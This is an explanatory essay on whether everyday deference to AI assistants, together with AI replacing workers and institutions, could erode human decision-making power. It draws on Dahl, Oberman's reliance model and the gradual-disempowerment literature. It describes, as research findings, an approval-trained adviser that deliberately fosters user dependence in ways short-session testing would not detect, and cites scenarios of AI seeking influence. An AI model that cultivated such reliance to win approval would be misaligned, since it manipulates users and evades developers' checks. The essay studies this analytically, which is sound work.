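# How small acts of deferring to AI could add up to a loss of human agency

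## What counts as deferring to an AI, and what could be lost

Deferring to an AI means adopting its answer or choice in place of one's own judgement. Much of this deference concerns small matters. For example, a manager gets a testy message from a colleague about a missed deadline, pastes it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, asks what to reply, and sends the suggested answer unchanged. The reply is polite, concedes the colleague's point, and saves her five minutes. Some researchers worry that very many such episodes could add up to a shift of decision-making power away from people across a whole society. Others see an ordinary division of labour, like leaving one's taxes to an accountant. The dispute is hard to follow, and harder to settle, unless it is clear which uses of an assistant count as deferring and what kinds of power people might lose.

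### Deferring, delegating, agreeing and using a tool

The manager could have used the same assistant in other ways. If she had written the reply herself and asked only for a spelling check, she would have been using it as a tool, handing over a narrow step and keeping the reasoning herself. If she had told the assistant to answer all routine mail about deadlines, she would have been delegating, which means giving an AI a task or decision to carry out. If the assistant had pointed out that the colleague had warned her twice, and she had checked, found this was true and apologised for that reason, a good argument would have persuaded her.

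Whether a person uses AI as a tool or as a substitute for judgement depends on who does the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes the older pattern, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, as outsourcing a narrow, well-defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, while the person keeps control of how the problem is solved. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Surrender is the least attentive form of deference, but a person can also defer after thinking the matter over and concluding that the AI is more likely to be right. This can be sensible, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice.

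How often someone uses an AI is a poor guide to how much they defer to it or what they could lose. As *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out, two people may each call on an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the core of an argument. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) draws a similar distinction between learners who ask how to approach a problem, and so still get the practice of solving it, and learners who ask for the complete solution and lose most of that practice.

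Persuasion is harder to tell from deference, because in both cases the person ends up agreeing with the AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes between letting an AI's output replace the user's own reasons and weighing it alongside them. A serious argument for replacement is that if a source reliably outperforms the user, giving any weight to her own hunches risks making her less accurate. Lange still prefers weighing, in part because an AI shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or self-doubt, that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. A rough test is whether the person would still accept the conclusion if it came from a different source. The manager has deferred if she apologises only because the draft did, but not if she apologises because the colleague did warn her twice, since she would then do so whoever had pointed out the warnings.

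A single message can mix these. The team manager asked for wording, but what she sent also settled whether to concede the point, which she had not asked about. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, discuss someone who asks an AI how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. Help with the phrasing is plain offloading, but the assistant may add that the partner behaved inconsiderately, and the user may start an argument because of that. They contrast such cases with "research this; I'll decide", an arrangement in which the person keeps the final say. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) places users' stances on a range from instrumental reliance to near-total deference, and a user can move across most of that range in one afternoon.

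### Agency, and power in Dahl's sense

Agency is the capacity of a person or group to form its own aims and shape outcomes by acting on them. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, and acknowledge that definitions of agency remain contentious. They want assistants to hand consequential decisions, such as whether to quit a job, back to the user, because a person who lets an assistant choose becomes less the source of her own actions. But deferring on a small decision may well increase agency, as when a manager who cares a great deal about her team's product and not at all about the tone of her email leaves the email to an assistant.

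For power, the most useful account is an old one. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, starts from a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. All of them do, and nobody would credit him with power over the traffic, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns cars left at a crossing where most would have gone straight on does have such power. A has power over B, then, so far as A can bring B to act in a way B otherwise would not. Dahl puts a number on it:

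M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. The formula does not include A's intentions.

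Dahl calls the resources a person could draw on, such as a president's veto, the base of that person's power, and describes the base as inert until the person uses it. A formal right to decide is a base of this kind. Someone who holds that right can appear more powerful than they are. In Dahl's imaginary XYZ Corporation, the president announces each new policy and the top officials comply immediately, but an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand.

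In a more familiar case, software takes the place of the head of sales. A loan officer makes the final decision on loan applications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the applications she judges sound are approved, as are 20% of those she judges unsound. If we treat her judgement as the act, her power over the result is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Then the bank installs scoring software, and she slips into signing whatever it recommends. Among applications with the same score, those she would have judged sound are now approved at the same rate as those she would have judged unsound. Her M has therefore fallen to zero, although she still signs every decision and still has the right to refuse.

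The signatures would also mislead anyone who tried to measure her power from the records. Dahl ran into this problem when he ranked United States senators by their votes. A senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way would rank highest without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Identifying such a senator requires observations of what the senator did before the vote, and Dahl doubted that these would often exist. For the loan officer, the equivalent is a record of what she thought before she saw the score.

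### Power unused and power lost

In any one decision, the loan officer can still change the outcome by refusing the recommendation, provided the bank would honour her refusal. She has this ability even if she doesn't use it, which is why a single act of deference looks harmless. The European Union's AI Act protects this ability by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to July 2026.

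Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that the freedom to ignore advice in one exchange may not last through a long relationship. For example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, and she is still free to ignore the directions, but she no longer has a route of her own to use instead. The loss comes specifically from following the advice. A driver who infers from the recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and picks a third road, has used the advice to make her own plan, and Oberman leaves that response out of the model.

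Researchers have named three ways that a right to decide can become hard to use. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less when it usually works. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes the two as overlapping and attention as central to both. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. If a system recommends rejecting a loan application, a complacent loan officer signs the rejection without opening the file. An officer with automation bias opens the file and sees the applicant's steady income, but signs anyway. A deskilled officer reads the whole file but cannot judge what it shows about the applicant.

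Dahl confined power to relations among people, so his account doesn't fully cover cases where a machine shapes the result. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compares Dahl's account with another, which defines power as the ability to restrict outcomes. Decision-making power is best understood in this wider sense, as the ability to make an outcome different from what it would otherwise have been. The loan officer can then lose power without anyone gaining it, if nobody understands the software well enough to adjust it. If her employer can change the pattern of lending by adjusting the software, the employer gains some power.

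### From one conversation to a society

An argument that runs from the manager's email to a loss across society has to establish four things:

1. An act of deference lets the AI's lean into a decision.
2. Repetition changes the person's habits or skills.
3. The effects point the same way across many people.
4. Institutions that relied on independent human judgement lose it, and power moves.

A lean is the option an AI favours when several options are defensible. The manager could defensibly have apologised, held her ground or asked for a meeting, and an assistant whose drafts usually apologise leans towards apology. The lean affects her decision only if it changes something. If she would have apologised anyway, the assistant had no more effect than the man on Dahl's street corner. Guingrich and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of belief offloading. The AI's output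 must be a non-trivial cause of the belief, though the person may still feel that she reached it independently. Conceding a deadline is far less serious than what some researchers call situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up believing something false, making a value judgement that is not her own or acting against her values.

Deferring to an AI could change habits and skills over time. The manager might stop working out difficult replies in her head before she asks the AI, and after some years she might be unable to. Or neither might happen, because she still gets practice in hard conversations face to face. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* cites work suggesting that repeatedly handing tasks to an AI may impede particular skills, but warns against reading this as a general decline in thinking.

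For a wider loss of agency, changes in individuals also have to add up. If half of all assistants made people more conciliatory and half made them more combative, many people would change but the average might not. Guingrich and colleagues observe that most users talk to one of a few systems, chiefly ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which is one reason to expect changes in a common direction. Correlated deference means that many people defer to systems that lean the same way, so they make similar errors and choices. People can lose skills even if the systems don't lean the same way. If everyone stops drafting difficult replies themselves, fewer people will be able to write them, whatever the AI's drafts recommend.

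Many institutions depend on people judging separately. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the AI Act bars the organisation using the system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions where the law considers this disproportionate, for example in policing and border control. The second person is useful because she may make different mistakes from the first. If both ask the same AI assistant whether the faces match, their two verifications are closer to one judgement. The organisation may notice and fix this, for instance by having each person record a verdict before consulting anything. If it doesn't, whoever selects or tunes the assistant can change results that two people used to decide independently. Institutions can also hand decisions to AI directly by replacing the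 people, which is an important part of the view known as gradual disempowerment.

The chain can break at any link. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which maps routes from AI to extinction or permanent loss of human control, holds that each step in such a route needs its own argument. It notes that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Someone who gives each of four links a 70 per cent chance, granted the links before it, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent. Evidence for one link is also not evidence for the next. An experiment in which people follow bad advice bears on whether a lean enters their decisions, but not on whether they reason any worse a year later. Proof that the doctors at one hospital had lost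 a skill would not settle whether that hospital's second opinions catch fewer errors.

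## The view that small acts of deference build up into lost control

The worry about small acts of deference to AI is that a long run of sensible choices can lead to a result that the people making them would have rejected in advance. Those who hold this view rarely claim that any single act is a mistake. A manager who sends an AI assistant's reply unchanged, for example, saves five minutes and probably offends nobody. Long before AI assistants existed, economists and philosophers studied how individually sensible choices can add up to an unwanted result.

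### Kahn's railway and Parfit's torturers

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. The trains were the one reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, but on ordinary days most travellers drove, flew or took a bus, so the railway lost money and ended the service. Travellers chose how to travel one trip at a time, and no single trip noticeably affected whether the trains survived. Kahn thought travellers might well have paid something to keep the trains available for days when nothing else ran, but nobody offered them that choice.

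A hundred people's small choices can therefore produce an outcome they would have voted against. Kahn's argument applies to anything that needs enough customers to cover its running costs, when nobody can pay just to keep the option open. The small effects add up because every missed fare reduces the same railway's revenue. But the result is a mistake only if the travellers would have preferred to pay rather than lose the trains.

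A bank's ability to assess loans without software could disappear as Ithaca's passenger trains did. Maintaining that ability costs money, and it is most valuable when the software fails. Each loan officer who signs a recommendation without reading it gives the bank slightly less reason to keep paying for that ability. But a bank has an advantage over Ithaca's travellers because its board can consider directly whether to keep the ability, and can decide to fund some staff who still have it.

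In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers who each have one victim. At first, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

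Parfit's case shows that a contribution isn't excused by being too small to notice. It doesn't help predict whether contributions will add up, because Parfit stipulates that every button turns every switch the same way. If half the buttons turned the switches back, nobody would be in pain. Acts of deference are not guaranteed to add up. They also differ morally from pressing the buttons, because the manager gains something from her five minutes and much of any harm falls on her.

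In both examples the small acts are independent, so one torturer's press does not make the next torturer more likely to press. The recent arguments about AI add feedback, in which deferring today changes the circumstances or habits that affect a person's decision tomorrow.

### Compounding, and competition between teams

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that episodes of situational disempowerment compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief, or on a value judgement that isn't her own, may end up in a situation that reflects the distortion, and she makes her next decision from there. They compare this to the way people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship.

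Suppose the assistant tends to draft apologetic replies, and the manager concedes several deadlines that she would have contested if she had written the replies herself. Other departments learn that her team gives way and begin to set it tighter deadlines. The next testy message is about a deadline that her earlier replies helped to create. This time she may think the matter through carefully, without the assistant, and decide to apologise because her team really is late. Her reasoning is sound, but she would not have chosen the situation she is in.

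This compounding doesn't require a person to lose any skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time, and so asks an AI to draft her public comment on a development that would clear it. If the draft misstates her position, her action goes against her values, even though she understands the facts and could have written the comment herself. Only episodes of deference that distort beliefs, value judgements or actions feed the compounding. Sharma and colleagues observe that children appropriately defer to parents, and they don't count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering when people gain satellite navigation.

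Their evidence cannot show how often small acts of deference compound. For privacy reasons they examined single transcripts, and compounding would take place over months or years. They did find users who sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This regret is evidence of harm, but it may also limit compounding, since a person who recognises a mistake may write the next message herself.

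Competition could weaken that correction. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with AI-assisted teams of people before competing directly with autonomous AI systems. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work departs systematically from the values that people working alone would express, a growing share of economically and culturally important work would depart from human values.

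Suppose one of a town's two newspapers has an editor who writes and selects stories by hand. The other's editor uses an AI assistant that tends to select stories about conflict, and publishes five times as many stories for the same money. If advertisers choose the paper with more stories, the town's news becomes more quarrelsome, even if neither editor wanted that. The editor who works by hand can see the problem and still go out of business. This is the strongest reply to the suggestion that people will stop deferring once they dislike the results. But it holds only if customers cannot or will not reward the difference. Readers who dislike quarrelsome news might pay for the slower paper, and the assisted editor might instruct the assistant to choose differently. Sharma and colleagues present the argument as a conditional and do not estimate how likely its conditions are.

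### Losing control when nothing takes it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires more than command over the things around us, since a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. Under this definition, small acts of deference could add up to a loss of control even if no machine seizes anything, because people can lose control without an AI gaining it. They can also lose it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

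On their account, being in control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise, a condition the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. And the aims of an organisation's parts must fit well enough with those of the whole.

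These requirements help explain how a series of delegations, each worth making on its own terms, could undo control. Suppose a bank wants to lend to sound small businesses. It adopts software that summarises applications, because the summaries are accurate and save hours of reading. Later it lets the software score the applications, because the scores predict defaults better than its officers do. Then it automates the offers and refusals, and employs fewer officers because they have little left to do. When a flood closes half the shops in a town, the software treats temporarily closed shops as failing businesses, and the bank has too few experienced people to reassess the files. Each step saved money when the bank took it, but the bank never considered whether it should remain able to lend sensibly after a flood.

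Chin and colleagues stress that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If the bank's board can recognise bad lending and replace the software, it has given up control of individual loans but kept control of the lending business, which is probably what it wanted. The argument that small acts of delegation add up to lost control is therefore much stronger where people also delegate the checking. If the board learns how lending is going only from reports that the same software writes, it may not find out about the flooded town until the shops there have closed for good.

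### A model of advice that people are free to ignore

Oberman has modeled growing reliance on AI mathematically to challenge boxing, a long-standing proposal to make a powerful AI safe by allowing it only to answer questions. Boxing relies on people being free to ignore the answers, but Oberman doubts that this freedom will protect them over a long relationship with the AI.

The central quantity in the model is the influence coefficient, e, which is the probability that a person follows the adviser's recommendation in a given round. Otherwise, she does what she would have done anyway. If e is 0.2, a driver follows the assistant at one junction in five, on average, and her own route at the other four.

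Dahl defines power as a difference between two probabilities, and the coefficient is the driver's power in this sense if her intention is treated as the act. Whatever the assistant recommends, her probability of turning left is exactly 1 − e higher when she intends to turn left than when she intends to turn right. At e = 0.2, her power over her next turn is 0.8.

Reliance changes from one round to the next as follows:

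next e = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here d is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and h is how strongly the exchange builds new reliance. Because h applies only to the remaining 1 − e, reliance grows more slowly as it approaches 1 and never exceeds it. In Oberman's version, h depends on the message. A flattering message that encourages dependence has a high h, and other messages may have an h of zero.

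If h stays the same from round to round, reliance settles at a resting level, where the amount gained equals the amount lost. Setting next e equal to e gives:

de = h(1 − e), so e = h/(h + d)

When reliance builds and fades at equal rates (h = d), the driver ends up following the advice half the time. When reliance fades one fifth as fast as it builds, it settles at 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83, which leaves the driver's power over her own turns at about 0.17.

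The resting level depends only on the ratio of h to d, but their absolute sizes determine how quickly a person gets there. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − h − d. Here are two people who start with no reliance and build it at the same rate, but lose it at different rates:

| Rounds of use | e when h = 0.05, d = 0.05 | e when h = 0.05, d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
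| 10 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Resting level | 0.50 | 0.83 |

After ten rounds it would be hard to tell these two people apart, although one will eventually keep half of her power over her own actions and the other about a sixth. In the equation, growth in reliance can also always be reversed. If the messages stop building reliance, it fades, halving in about 69 rounds at d = 0.01. Growing reliance is therefore not enough to cause a permanent loss of control. Something must also keep reliance high or do lasting damage before it fades.

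### When building reliance pays

The way developers train AI systems could help keep reliance high. Oberman models an adviser rewarded for the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. The less useful answer gets less approval in that round. But in the model, a reliant user second-guesses answers less and rates them higher, so extra reliance raises approval in every later round.

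In Oberman's worked example, a reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval but raises e from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in each later round. Each round's approval counts 5 per cent less than the previous round's, and reliance does not fade during a session. If the adviser sends the message in the first round of a 15-round session, the discounted gains over the 14 later rounds total 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to build reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

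The number 15 is specific to this example. If the reliance-building message reduced approval by half as much, it would be worth sending in sessions of only seven rounds. More generally, the same system with the same reward can be harmless in short sessions and build dependence in long ones, so a developer that tests it only in short sessions would see no sign of the problem. If the relationship has no length limit, the best strategy in the example is to build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when e reaches about 0.47. If later approval loses 1 per cent of its value per round instead of 5, the stopping point rises to about 0.90.

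Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is some evidence for the link Oberman assumes between dependence and approval, but it doesn't confirm the link, because those users may have liked flattering or decisive answers whether or not they had come to rely on the system.

### What a cap or a reset would protect

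Oberman proves that developers cannot guarantee much by checking, before release, that people do not rely on the system too heavily, because later conversations will change how much people rely on it. He compares two safeguards that operate from outside the conversation.

A cap limits reliance, e, to a fixed level. A bank might impose one by requiring each loan officer to decide at least four files in five without seeing a score, which would hold e at or below 0.2. In Oberman's simplest example, the officer could then secure at least 80 per cent of the value she could obtain alone, however bad the advice. But training on approval would still reward a system for pushing her reliance up to the cap.

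A memory reset restarts the relationship between user and system at fixed intervals. If the intervals are short enough, the system never benefits from building reliance, so it has no incentive to do so. The reset does not limit the system's influence within a session, and it works less well if the user's habit of deferring remains. Wiping an assistant's memory does not make a driver start checking the map again. Oberman notes that influence can stay high when a trusting user begins each session already inclined to comply.

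Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened. In another of Oberman's examples, a bad state is impossible to leave once entered, and the adviser always pushes towards it. Even with influence capped at 0.05, the person has only about an 8 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 50) of avoiding that state for 50 rounds. Selling a family business would be such a decision. This example is the model's closest match to the compounding that Sharma and colleagues describe, because the damage lies in the person's situation and remains even if she later stops relying on the adviser.

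Oberman argues that a person who relies heavily on an adviser loses power even when the advice is good. If the adviser only ever recommends what she would have done anyway, her life goes exactly as it would have without it, but she could no longer reliably resist its recommendations if they changed. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when someone has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if they never do. A person who cares only about results will see no loss until the advice turns bad.

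The model leaves out a good deal, much of which Oberman lists himself. It holds the person's wants fixed, so it cannot represent an adviser that gradually changes what she cares about. It excludes people who use advice to form their own plans, who may keep more power than the model implies. It assumes the person's unaided skill never declines, so it understates the loss of power if disuse erodes that skill. It treats reliance as a single number, though a person may trust an assistant about traffic and not about her marriage. The results concern one person and one adviser, so they cannot establish a loss across a society.

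Two further assumptions affect how far the results can be trusted. The first is that the person has no control over e, so she cannot notice that she has stopped checking and decide to start again, as many people do after one bad set of directions. The second, in the part of the model about approval, is that an ordinary helpful answer adds nothing to reliance, whereas the driver in Oberman's own illustration stopped checking because the directions were usually right. If accuracy itself builds reliance, reliance will grow even when the system has no incentive to encourage it, and removing the incentive will not be enough. The model shows that a slide into dependence is possible under stated conditions, but how far real people slide depends on h and d, which Oberman chose for illustration and did not measure.

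### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. The study defined one risk, loss of human agency and autonomy, as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control, and as a result people may feel disempowered, become less able to shape their lives or grow "cognitively enfeebled". Participants rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

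The panel took the risk seriously but did not rank it near the top. Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information) or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from loss of agency at 5 to 10 per cent, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

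These ratings could be too high or too low. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But the ratings could be too low because the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of agency. A society in which people slowly stopped making their own decisions but stayed healthy and prosperous might score quite low. Five years is also a short time for the effects of a slow process to appear in the ratings.

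The experts' written reasons are closer to the argument about accumulation than the scores are. One gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if current practices continue and 5 per cent with pragmatic precautions, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. A third imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by the same two companies, which would weaken people's critical thinking and increase the companies' influence.

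## The view that people lose influence through jobs and institutions

On another view, conversations with AI are at most a symptom of the problem. People influence the economy, culture and the state largely because all three depend on human participation. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. If AI can fill those roles better or more cheaply, people will lose the influence that came with them. Whether a company still employs managers would then matter much more than whether a manager uses AI to write apologies.

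Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people and organisations could erode human influence just by following their ordinary incentives, even if no AI system seeks power and there is no sudden jump in what AI can do.

### Why societies serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests, though with terrible exceptions. One reason is that people control these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The other is that the systems run on human labour and thought, so they would stop working if they neglected people too badly. This second, implicit form of control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

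In the economy, people have influence as workers and as consumers, and the two depend on each other. Someone who buys a coffee every morning helps decide what the café sells, but she can afford it only because she earns a wage. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink as a share of the economy, and so will most people's influence as consumers, unless they get money some other way.

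Governments need people as well. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate children and keep workers healthy. It also has to avoid enraging the public, because its police and soldiers come from that public and might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, and AI systems did most of the policing and drafted most of the laws, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk to itself, though it might well continue to hold elections.

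The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. A government that stops needing its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same parallel, but wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Many citizens of those countries live comfortably but have little say in government, which fits the argument better. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions may still make a government listen.

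The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now every ideology has needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out when their communities failed. If AI systems produce, select and respond to most cultural content, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which now adopt the same persona with little prompting. But much of this spread depended on people finding Sydney fascinating, so the case is only weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

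### How losses spread, and why holding back is costly

The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This could keep people fed and housed, but they would then depend on the government for money, and it would need very little from the citizens who used to fund it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's influence over the economy would then rest on their influence over the state.

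In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, a personal essay, Kulveit complains that people keep answering concerns about one system by pointing to another. When asked about jobs, they point to the state; when asked about the state, they point to democratic culture; and when asked about culture, they suggest an economic or political fix. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but objects that a falling need for people weakens all of these systems at once.

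Losses can also spread when those who gain power in one system use it in another. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same to defeat rules that keep people in work. But people can also use the power they have in one system to repair losses in another. Voters who still have political power can use it to protect their incomes, as they have done before. Kulveit and colleagues show that losses could spread from one system to the next, but not that they would usually spread faster than people could repair them.

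They expect repairs to fail mainly because of competition. Suppose one bank requires an officer to read every loan application and its rival lets software decide. The rival can lend faster and more cheaply. It can copy its software for the price of the computing, whereas a new officer needs years of training. It also avoids the payroll taxes and workplace rules that apply to employees. The argument about AI-assisted teams relied on similar pressure, but those teams still included people.

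The first organisations to hand decisions to AI probably won't feel that they are losing anything. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its competitors, which encourages them to do the same. Later, a board changes direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the authority to overrule the AI, but doing so has become very expensive.

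Countries face the same pressure from one another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore regard most limits on AI's role as stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

On this view, disempowerment could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since growth and living standards could both look excellent.

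### Christiano's earlier account

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and count which ones work, but trial and error is not enough to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly measure success. Christiano therefore expected powerful systems to deliver results such as profit and low reported crime, which would gradually diverge from what people wanted. A police force rewarded for fewer complaints, for instance, may learn to suppress them.

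At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. In time the systems would become too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people could not then go back. Once they had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the system they had built could stop them from trying.

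Christiano presented this as a result of failing to make AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system did what its operator asked, because the operators would have less reason to care about everyone else. The second part of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, but the argument about replacement does not depend on this scenario.

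### What careful users could not prevent

The two views differ most clearly over a society of sharp, sceptical AI users. A loan officer who reads every file, catches the software's mistakes and never defers has protected her power if small acts of deference are the main danger. If replacement is the main danger, the bank may still dismiss her because the software's mistakes cost less than her salary. In Dahl's terms, an officer who defers still has the base of her power but doesn't use it, while losing her job would take that base away. Better training in critical thinking might help an officer who defers, but it would not help one who has lost her job.

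Studies of chats would therefore miss much of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate figure, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For politics, the measures they suggest include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Their argument is also a reason to track where governments get their revenue and how many people work in armies, courts and tax offices.

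Wages could be a misleading early sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last. Good pay in the early years would therefore be weak evidence against their view. The view is also hard to test early, because wages would rise in an ordinary boom too.

### How deference could speed up replacement

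People could lose influence both through small acts of deference and through changes in jobs and institutions, and each process could reinforce the other. Deference can contribute to job losses as well as result from them, because it makes workers cheaper to replace. If a loan officer signs whatever the software recommends, the bank can remove her and save her salary without changing its lending. If she instead overrules the software in one case in ten and is usually right, the bank has a reason to keep her.

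When firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, they may stop investing in the skill, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." If banks stop training junior officers, in ten years they will have few experienced ones and will need the software more. Replacing some officers can also increase deference, because those who remain have more files each and less time to question any recommendation.

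Machines can replace workers who don't defer to them, as power looms displaced weavers. If a machine does the whole job well enough, an employer can adopt it no matter how carefully the staff use their own judgement. Deference is likely to matter most in the many jobs where AI is good but not yet good enough to work alone, because an employer's decision to keep someone in such a job depends on what that person adds.

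### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, accepts much of this argument but disputes its conclusion. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own it. Governments can tax that income and share it out. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want.

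This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is much less comforting to someone who owns no shares in an AI company. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson's colleague Rose Hadshar described labour as something valuable that everyone has and nobody can seize. Dividends and state payments lack that protection, because both depend on a government continuing to honour them. Most people could lose their decision-making power on both Davidson's and Kulveit's accounts, though the two disagree about who would gain it.

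Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's effective control if the systems are competent and pursue what people want. Because the process is gradual, he expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond then, though this depends on whether they will still have the means to respond.

### Resistance, and what gives it force

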